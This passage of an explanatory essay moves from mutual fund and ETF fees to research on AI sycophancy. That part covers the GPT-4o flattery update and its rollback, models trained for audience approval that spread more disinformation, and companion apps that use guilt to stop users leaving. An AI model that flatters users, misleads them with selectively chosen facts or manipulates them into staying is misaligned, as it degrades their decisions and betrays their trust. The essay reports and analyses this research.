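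The change in how advisers are paid makes the fall in fund fees look better for investors than it is. Suppose an adviser charges 1 per cent of a client's savings each year and puts them in an index fund that charges 0.05 per cent. The client pays 1.05 per cent in total, about what the average share fund charged in 1996. She may get better advice than she would have then, and she has probably avoided a load, but she hasn't saved the difference between the two fund fees.

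Academics and journalists argued for index funds from the start. The economist Burton Malkiel recommended the idea in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973), and Paul Samuelson publicly called for somebody to try it the next year. This advocacy gave employers and advisers reasons to choose index funds, but it can't have been enough by itself, since the funds still had less than a fifth of the market 34 years after the first one opened.

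### Choosing badly among identical funds

Savers have also kept making expensive mistakes with index funds themselves. Funds that track the S&P 500 hold the same shares, so they differ in hardly anything except price. Yet Hortacsu and Syverson (2004), in *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that these funds were as numerous, and their fees as widely spread, as one would expect from the rest of the industry. Fees were still widely spread in 2025, when, according to Li's figures, the cheapest tenth of index mutual funds holding shares charged 0.04 per cent or less and the most expensive tenth charged at least 1.49 per cent. Some of these funds track narrower or more costly indexes than the S&P 500, but that can hardly justify so large a gap.

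Choi and colleagues tested whether people buy expensive index funds for the service they include, as the industry had argued. They asked 730 people to divide an imaginary $10,000 among four real S&P 500 funds, and paid some or all of them according to how the funds then performed. The participants were Harvard office staff, Harvard undergraduates and Wharton business students, so they were better educated than most investors. They dealt only with the researchers and got no advice or customer service from the funds, so they had no reason to pay higher fees for service. Each staff member who chose the most expensive fund instead of the cheapest gave up $94.

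Almost nobody minimised fees. Staff who received only the funds' official prospectuses paid 2 percentage points more than they needed to, and students who did so paid over 1 point more. Among participants who also received a single page listing the fees and their dollar amounts, 90 per cent of the staff and undergraduates and 81 per cent of the business students still failed to put all their money in the cheapest fund.

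Many participants were looking at past returns. A fund that opened before a good year for the market could advertise a higher return since its launch, even though all four funds tracked the same index. The researchers had deliberately picked funds so that this misleading figure rose with the fees. Their result therefore shows how easily capable people make mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do so with their own savings. The researchers' estimate that ordinary investors in S&P 500 funds overpaid by $206 million in 2007 is a better guide to real losses. This was more than half of the yearly fees they paid, but only 0.12 per cent of the money they had invested, because most of it was already in low-fee funds.

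Investors' statements about fees are a poor guide to what they pay. More than nine in ten households that own mutual funds say they reviewed the costs before buying, according to InvestmentNews' *What really matters to mutual fund investors?*. In the experiment, the business students said fees had mattered most to them, while the undergraduates said fees had mattered little, but the business students paid no less in fees.

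Brown and colleagues' work helps explain why cheap funds took so long to win. They estimate that only 3 to 5 per cent of investors reconsider their index funds in a given month, and a cheap new fund typically needs about five years to reach a good size. The bigger obstacle was that investors struggled to tell which fund was best for them. In their model, if every investor reconsidered every month, the average fee paid by ordinary investors would fall by only 22 per cent, because many people would move from one expensive fund to another. It would fall by 52 per cent if investors could easily identify the best fund for them, and by 81 per cent with both changes.

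### Paying for reassurance

The economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny give a more generous account of high fees in *Money Doctors* (2015). They compare investment managers to family doctors, whose patients value them partly out of trust. Suppose a nervous saver, left to herself, would keep her money in the bank at 2 per cent. A manager she trusts persuades her to buy shares that return 6 per cent, and charges her 1 per cent. She earns 5 per cent, which is less than she would have earned from an index fund but much more than from the bank.

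Whether the manager has exploited the investor depends on the comparison, because she is worse off than a well-informed buyer but better off than she would have been alone. The argument is a good defence of advisers who calm people down in a crash or get them to invest at all. It is a much weaker defence of an S&P 500 fund that charges 1 per cent and never speaks to its customers. People who chose expensive funds in Choi and colleagues' experiment did not seem reassured either, since they were less confident than the others that they had chosen well, although they had no adviser to comfort them.

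Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny also conclude that when clients are wrongly enthusiastic about a type of investment, a manager who depends on their trust does better by selling it to them than by arguing against it.

### Funds for every fashion

Once fees on broad index funds had fallen close to zero, companies that wanted higher margins had to sell something else. Many chose specialised ETFs, which follow a single industry or theme, such as cannabis, vegan products or working from home. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly every equity ETF that had traded in America. At the end of 2019, specialised ETFs held 18 per cent of the money and brought in about 35 per cent of the fees, so they charged roughly two and a half times as much per dollar invested as broad ones.

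In the five years after launch, specialised ETFs lost about 30 per cent compared with other investments of similar risk. Fees explain little of this. Companies tended to launch a fund after its theme had been in the news and the relevant shares had already risen a long way. A new ETF can reach the market in as little as 75 days, while its theme is still popular but often too late for investors to profit from it. Investors in broad ETFs favoured lower fees, while investors in specialised ones ignored fees and followed past returns, much as the participants in the experiment had done.

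Ben-David and colleagues considered whether investors might accept these losses in exchange for insurance against some other risk, or for the satisfaction of backing a cause. They found no sign that the funds served as insurance, and backing a cause fits poorly with the way investors pulled their money out after bad results. Customers do learn that a particular fund was a mistake, and specialised ETFs close much more often than broad ones, but by then there are new themes to sell. Most of the 30 per cent that investors lost went to whoever sold the overpriced shares, not to the fund company, so the company's fee is a very poor measure of the harm.

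Leveraged funds are a more recent example. Evens and McCann count 1,538 fund launches in 2025, one in five of them leveraged share funds, which charged an average fee of 1.17 per cent. Many of these aim to double the daily movement of one company's shares. Lange (2026), in *Charlie Bilello Calls Leveraged Single-Stock ETFs 'One of the Worst Financial Innovations'*, explains why this doesn't double the return over longer periods. If a share rises 10 per cent one day and falls 10 per cent the next, it ends down 1 per cent, but a fund that doubles each day's movement gains 20 per cent, loses 20 per cent and ends down 4 per cent. After ten such pairs of days, the share is down about 10 per cent and the fund about 34 per cent. The same arithmetic helps the investor when the share rises steadily, and a day trader may have a use for these funds, but somebody who expects twice the share's return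 over a year has misunderstood them.

Lange cites an X post by the market commentator Bilello that puts the median investor's return in such funds at −38 per cent and the management fees at more than $500 million. The return figure proves little without a stated period or method. By November 2026, fund companies had lined up ten leveraged funds for shares in the AI company Anthropic, even though nobody could yet buy the shares, according to *Wall Street Already Has 10 Leveraged Anthropic ETFs Lined Up* (Ehsan, 2026). Many such funds fail. *Leverage Shares Is Shutting Down 13 Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (Mauck, 2026) reports that one company closed 13 funds in October because too few people had bought them.

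This is close to what Akerlof and Shiller would predict. Companies try anything that might sell, and when competition removes the profit from one weakness, they look for another. Here regulators have set the limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for public comment on "novel" ETFs in June, after repeatedly refusing to approve funds that would multiply a share's movements by three to five. McGee and Gillison, reporting for Reuters, quote a Morningstar analyst who feared that such products would make public markets "more of a casino". In November an SEC official confirmed that the agency would allow no more than double, according to *The SEC’s Investment Management Chief Said 3x and 5x Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s Leveraged ETF Push Gets New Twist With Hourly Bets* (2026) reports that one company had already applied to sell funds that double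 a share's movements over a few hours instead of a day.

Index funds have still saved people money. ETFs that track the main share indexes remain the largest part of the ETF market, and a saver who owns one can ignore the rest. The new funds harm a different and probably smaller group of people, who are looking for excitement or a quick profit, and lower fees would do little to protect them.

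## Whether users prefer AI assistants that flatter them

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts warrant. A user cannot easily tell whether an assistant praises her plans because they are good, whereas a saver can look up what a fund charges. If users prefer sycophantic assistants, competing companies have a reason to supply them.

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. Suppose Dana tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job and open a café. The assistant can flatter her by calling the idea brave, agree with her by endorsing the plan, or argue one-sidedly by listing only the reasons for it. These behaviours don't always occur together. An assistant can call the idea brave but advise against it, or list only true points in its favour without praising it. Agreement is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted, so *From Preference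 Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

The parts of a sycophantic chatbot's replies that people enjoy may not be the parts that mislead them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which one-sided facts did most to make people's attitudes more extreme, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable.

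### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that people prefer sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 11 AI models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure that is easy to misread.

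The figure of 47 is almost certainly in percentage points. In the 2025 draft of Cheng and colleagues' paper, people who took a clear position on general requests for advice endorsed the asker's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' average was 47 higher, and the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which puts the average model at about 86 per cent, more than twice the human rate. The draft also used Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases, against a human rate of zero, and a gap above zero can only be in percentage points. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may be less kind than a friend would be.

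In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used one that did not. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic version's answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

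Participants still preferred the flattering AI. They rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted it more, and Fortune (2026) reports that 13 per cent more of them were likely to use it again. According to The Decoder, neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying that the advice came from an AI protected people from its influence.

However, these experiments compared support with something close to criticism. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the alternative in one experiment was a model instructed to be critical but polite. People who prefer support to criticism might still prefer an impartial adviser to either.

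In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), each of 500 participants briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This is good evidence that a small majority of people prefer sycophancy when they talk about their own lives, at least for the first few minutes.

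### Everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much broader test and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a list of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

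The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. In each of the 30 tasks, it flattered people and agreed with them on average, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. Experts had similarly overestimated the mistakes of payday borrowers.

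Conlon and Schwardmann think the other 38 per cent of considerations explain the result. One participant was deciding how many tedious counting jobs to take for pay, and leaned towards taking more. The assistant agreed that this could raise his earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. One point that somebody has overlooked may matter more than several she has already considered. In tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted also made smaller errors.

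Chatting seemed to push people further in the direction they were leaning in only one of the 30 tasks, which was deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee. With that many tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent, and chatting with it had no clear effect on choices. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit of advice without making decisions more extreme than with no advice. The balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least.

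Users did not want the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny. By comparison, using the newer model GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points. The results are much better evidence that users did not want more sycophancy than that they disliked it.

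Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. The models had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024. Even if the small upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version. The comparison dates from the first half of 2026, so it leaves out the newest models.

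### Why the results differ

The subject of the conversation is probably part of the explanation. Someone told that she treated her sister badly has to revise her opinion of herself, while few people mind learning that they miscalculated a tax bill. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some support for this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers and choose the better one. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent, a gap of about 9 points. The gap was 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. But in a dataset of judgements from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often, so the preference also depends on who is judging and what they have been told to look for.

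The studies also differed in what they compared sycophancy with. Cheng and colleagues used an AI that withheld support, while Conlon and Schwardmann used no AI at all. In an additional study of conflicts with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral assistant. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from not hearing criticism, which a neutral assistant would not have offered either. This is uncertain because the two studies asked about different outcomes.

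Another possibility is that today's models already flatter people about as much as they like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: an ordinary one, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two instructed to be more sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary version 4.4. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. The more sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

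The preferences look more consistent when we arrange the studies by the levels of sycophancy they compared.

| Study | Less sycophantic option | More sycophantic option | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Withholds support | Typical of commercial models | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Supports the user's views | More sycophantic (55%) |
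| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary model | More sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Two stronger versions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Stronger version | Less sycophantic, very slightly |

People dislike getting less sycophancy than they are used to, but they don't seem to want more. This would explain most of the apparent conflict, although nobody has tested the whole range of sycophancy on personal conflicts and everyday decisions in one experiment.

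People's preferences may also depend partly on the manner of the answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates the two by rewording answers to moral questions so that they engaged more with the asker's view but reached the same judgement. The rewording raised quality ratings by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for human-written comments, but by only 0.13 points for AI-written answers, perhaps because those were already tactful. An honest assistant can therefore win some approval through tact, but most models may have little left to gain from it.

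Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas people use assistants for months or years. The longest, by Ibrahim and colleagues, had 1,364 participants, most of whom held 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral assistant (5.5 against 5.7 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others and their mood was no worse.

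The assistant in that study forgot each conversation when it ended, but many commercial assistants now remember their users. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. The long-run effects could therefore be larger than those in the experiment. But people might also tire of flattery, and the three-week experiment was too short to test that.

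### How users notice flattery

Some users notice when an AI assistant flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users tested the assistant by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, posing as somebody else, or putting the same request to a rival chatbot. Some wrote standing instructions to make it more critical. Others wanted the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma. Because people who complain about flattery have already noticed it, the forum data cannot be used to estimate how many users never notice it.

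Agreement is harder to notice when it comes without compliments. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) found that an assistant lost trust when it complimented users and shifted its position towards theirs, but gained trust when it shifted its position and kept a neutral tone. The mild dark patterns that shoppers tolerated similarly influenced people without provoking much anger.

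### Misled by true facts

An assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who starts out undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices one of the two possible views and is more likely to voice the one she finds more probable. The assistant then sees two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her one of them. An impartial assistant picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what she just said, if it has one.

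Suppose she happens to voice the false view. Only 40 per cent of facts support it, but the chance that at least one of the two does is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

so she hears support for the false view 64 per cent of the time. If she thinks the assistant picks at random, one such fact raises her confidence in the false view from 50 to 60 per cent. That makes her more likely to voice it again and hear more support for it. Once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it, she is over 99 per cent sure of something false. Her reasoning was correct throughout, except that she didn't know how the assistant chose its facts.

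Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. She became convinced of a false view much less often than a user without this knowledge, but still more often than with an impartial assistant. Assistants that selected which truths to tell her fooled her more often than those that invented facts, because the selection was harder to detect.

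The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Its user has no other source of information, while most people can ask a doctor or read a newspaper. The real assistants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also raised many opposing points, while the model's sycophant raises one only when it has nothing supportive to offer. The model best fits someone who spends weeks talking to a chatbot and few other people. Chandra and colleagues cite a group that has recorded almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. In two of the best-known cases, the users suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on.

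### Is it exploitation?

The strongest sign of exploitation is that many users mistake flattery for impartial advice. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as fair and honest, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. Users who make this mistake are naive consumers by the definition used for hidden fees.

It is much less clear that users would choose differently if they knew their assistant was flattering them. None of these experiments told people this and then let them choose again, and Ibrahim and colleagues list it as a question for future research. Many of their participants chose the sycophantic assistant because they felt understood, and they might keep choosing it for that reason. The Reddit users who instruct ChatGPT to criticise them resemble people who set time limits on their phones, which suggests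 that some users see their liking for praise as a weakness. Nobody has measured how many such users there are, or what they would give up for a franker assistant.

Whether users end up worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise, as it did for the nervous saver who paid a manager to get her into shares. People who took an ordinary assistant's advice on everyday decisions did better than people who had no advice, though they might have done better still with a franker assistant. Under repeated pressure to change their answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version of Naveed and Fain's model finished with 82 per cent right and the ordinary version with 60 per cent. But in a separate test, people who revised emails using the accuracy-first version's feedback did not write noticeably better ones.

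The harm in personal conflicts is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous disputes, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

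## What competing AI providers have reason to build

Users don't seem to want more flattery than their assistants already give them. But providers learn what users want mainly from ratings and usage figures, which can reward answers that please people without helping them.

### How approval enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The company next trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a question, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One common signal comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, so it can score millions of answers that nobody has read. Companies can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down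 ratings. Before release, they may run an A/B test and compare ratings or how often people come back.

Training can turn a slight preference among users into a strong habit in an assistant. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers. A reward model trained on their choices scores flattery slightly higher, and an assistant trained hard enough on that score may flatter nearly everyone, including the 45 per cent who preferred the other answer.

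### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

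Suppose a frank answer to Dana's café plan scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the frank answer. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer averages 6 and the flattering one 7, so training would favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the good results more weight than the few testers' unease and released the update.

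The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

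This is good evidence that a company can train a model to exploit a weakness without intending to, much as shopkeepers find profitable arrangements by trial and error. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is also evidence that a company need not keep whatever does best in its tests. But the flattery was unusually obvious, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it still measures what people like, and people can stay loyal to products that harm them, as smokers do.

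### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many users agreed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered about 57,000 posts and found a similar mixture. About 15 per cent were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15 per cent were about OpenAI's response and whether users could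 trust the company.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, since most users had no access to it. But OpenAI also said that the protests had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in response it added settings that let users make ChatGPT warmer or more enthusiastic.

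*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own substitutes before the February deadline. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported a proposal that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

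*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a company that finds such a model harmful will have trouble withdrawing it. But the protesters were not asking for the sycophantic update back, which had been gone for more than three months. Some may just have disliked losing a familiar tool. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users made similar complaints about that model's retirement in November 2026.

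### When rivalry helps the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that several flawed AI assistants can together serve a user almost as well as a perfect one. In its example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals are to help the patient recover and to sell its sponsor's drug. Suppose drug A would give a patient 6 units of benefit and drug B would give 8, and each company values a sale of its own drug at another 4.

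| | Patient's benefit | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Company A would recommend the wrong drug. But the average of the two companies' values is always the patient's benefit plus 2, so it ranks the drugs correctly. The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own:

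|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, each U is its value to one provider, the weights w add up to 1, and c is a constant. The inequality must hold for every action the user might take in every circumstance. In one version of the model, the user works out how well each assistant would serve her and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that, once no provider can gain by changing its assistant, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

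Suppose a user ended up more than 2ε worse off than she would be with the perfect assistant. Any provider could then win her over by offering that assistant. If none of them wanted to, every provider would have to like the bad outcome at least as much as the good one, so any weighted average of their interests would also rank it at least as high. But some weighted average is close enough to the user's own interests to rank the good outcome higher, so at least one provider must gain by switching.

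The argument fails if all the providers err in the same direction. If both companies made their extra 4 units from drug A, both would value it at 10 and drug B at 8, and no average of their valuations would favour drug B, the better drug. With ε at 2, the guarantee would allow the patient to lose up to 4 units, so it would not rule out prescribing drug A, which would make him lose only 2. Sycophancy may be an error of this kind, since all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's leaning.

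Even then, competition might help in a way that this model leaves out. The model's providers care about what the user does, no matter who advised her, while real companies earn money mostly from their own customers. A company could therefore profit by attracting users with franker advice, even if it would prefer that no company offered such advice. This works only if users recognise the better advice. The model assumes that they do, but people who mistake flattery for impartial advice often cannot.

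Collina and colleagues tested their assumption by giving one AI model 100 differently worded instructions for judging ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination matched the target judgements with about half the error of the best single version. This suggests that combining assistants removes accidental differences between them quite well. The test provides little evidence about errors that companies share because they all profit from those errors.

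### When more choice makes users worse off

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that competition can also make providers more alike. In the paper's setup, two platforms each choose one AI model to offer, and users go to whichever platform suits them better. Half the users belong to group A and half to group B. The scores show how well each model serves each group.

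| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only models 1 and 2 exist, the two platforms offer different models, and users get an average quality of 0.85. When model 3 becomes available, the platform with model 1 switches to it because it serves group A slightly better. The other platform now does better by switching too, since serving half of all users with model 3 is worth 0.42 to it, while keeping all of group B with model 2 is worth only 0.40. Once both platforms offer model 3, average quality falls to 0.84, because group A gains 0.01 while group B loses 0.03.

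In another example from Wei and colleagues, adding a third platform lowers users' welfare from about 0.215 to 0.210 because the platforms never stop changing models. These losses are small, and the researchers chose the numbers to show that such losses are possible. In their experiment with real image generators, extra platforms made users better off.

Nobody in these examples has a weakness or makes a mistake, so the loss is not exploitation. But the result matters for Collina and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on providers having different aims. If competition pushes every company towards the same popular model, it can remove the variety that would have protected users.

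### Models trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training models to win over an audience affects their honesty. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model played 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

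| Task and fault | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with the fault, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

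The models became less honest in five of these six cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of social media posts. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so winning an audience does not always require deception.

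The simulated audience could not check a claim, return a product or remember who had misled it, so the experiment left out most of the usual penalties for dishonesty. When El and Zou asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the customers would have come back.

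The experiment also tests the effect of training on approval more than the effect of competition. A monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its model on the same feedback and get the same result. Rivals matter if they make honest training too expensive, which the experiment did not test.

### How providers earn their money

Social media companies nearly always gain when people stay longer. AI companies often don't, because they pay for the computing power that every answer uses. Suppose an hour of chatting costs a provider 40 cents. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and chats for 10 hours leaves it with $16, while one who chats for 60 hours costs it $4 more than she pays. If the provider showed her adverts worth 60 cents an hour instead of charging a subscription, it would earn 20 cents for every hour she stayed.

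| Source of revenue | Effect of longer use on profit |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Lowers it, unless heavier users are more likely to renew |
| Pay-per-use | Raises it, if the price exceeds the computing cost |
| Business contract | Depends on whether the customer pays per employee or per use |
| Advertising | Raises it, if the adverts earn more than the computing costs |
| Companion app | Adds computing costs, but may sell subscriptions and extras |

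A provider that relies on subscriptions, like a gym, profits most from customers who pay every month and rarely use the service. It therefore has little reason to prolong conversations but a strong reason to stop people cancelling. Flattery could help it keep subscribers if it makes them fond of their assistant. A provider that charges by use has a reason to sell longer answers and more steps than a task needs, though customers who see the bill can compare it with a rival's.

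Advertising creates the clearest conflict between a provider's interests and its users'. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans in America, it said the adverts would not influence answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in the app. The next month Anthropic said it would keep its assistant Claude free of adverts, partly because they would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend using Claude. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so this promise costs it less than it would cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users.

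Outsiders can easily see whether an assistant shows adverts, but they can hardly check what a company optimises for. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the results the company compares in A/B tests. A company could use this data to find faults and still end up favouring versions that people use for longer, even if it never made time spent a goal.

### Companion apps

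Makers of companion apps sell the relationship itself, so they have more reason than makers of general assistants to encourage attachment. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. In about 40% of them, the app replied with something that might make the user stay, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that they were about to miss something. In experiments, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the app replied this way.

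People mostly kept chatting because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The needier, more coercive replies also made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good. A company that measured only conversation length would adopt these replies, while one that followed its customers for a year might drop them. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so it is unclear how many would really leave.

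Attached users may find leaving painful. Lai describes research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Its users spoke of deletion, departure or death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, but others believed theirs could exist only in the original app.

New York and California passed two of the earliest American laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and requires reminders for children to take a break. Neither specifically bans an app from pleading with an adult to stay, so most of the commercial incentive for such tactics remains, although general laws against deceptive practices may cover the worst cases.

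### Buyers who check, and users who can leave

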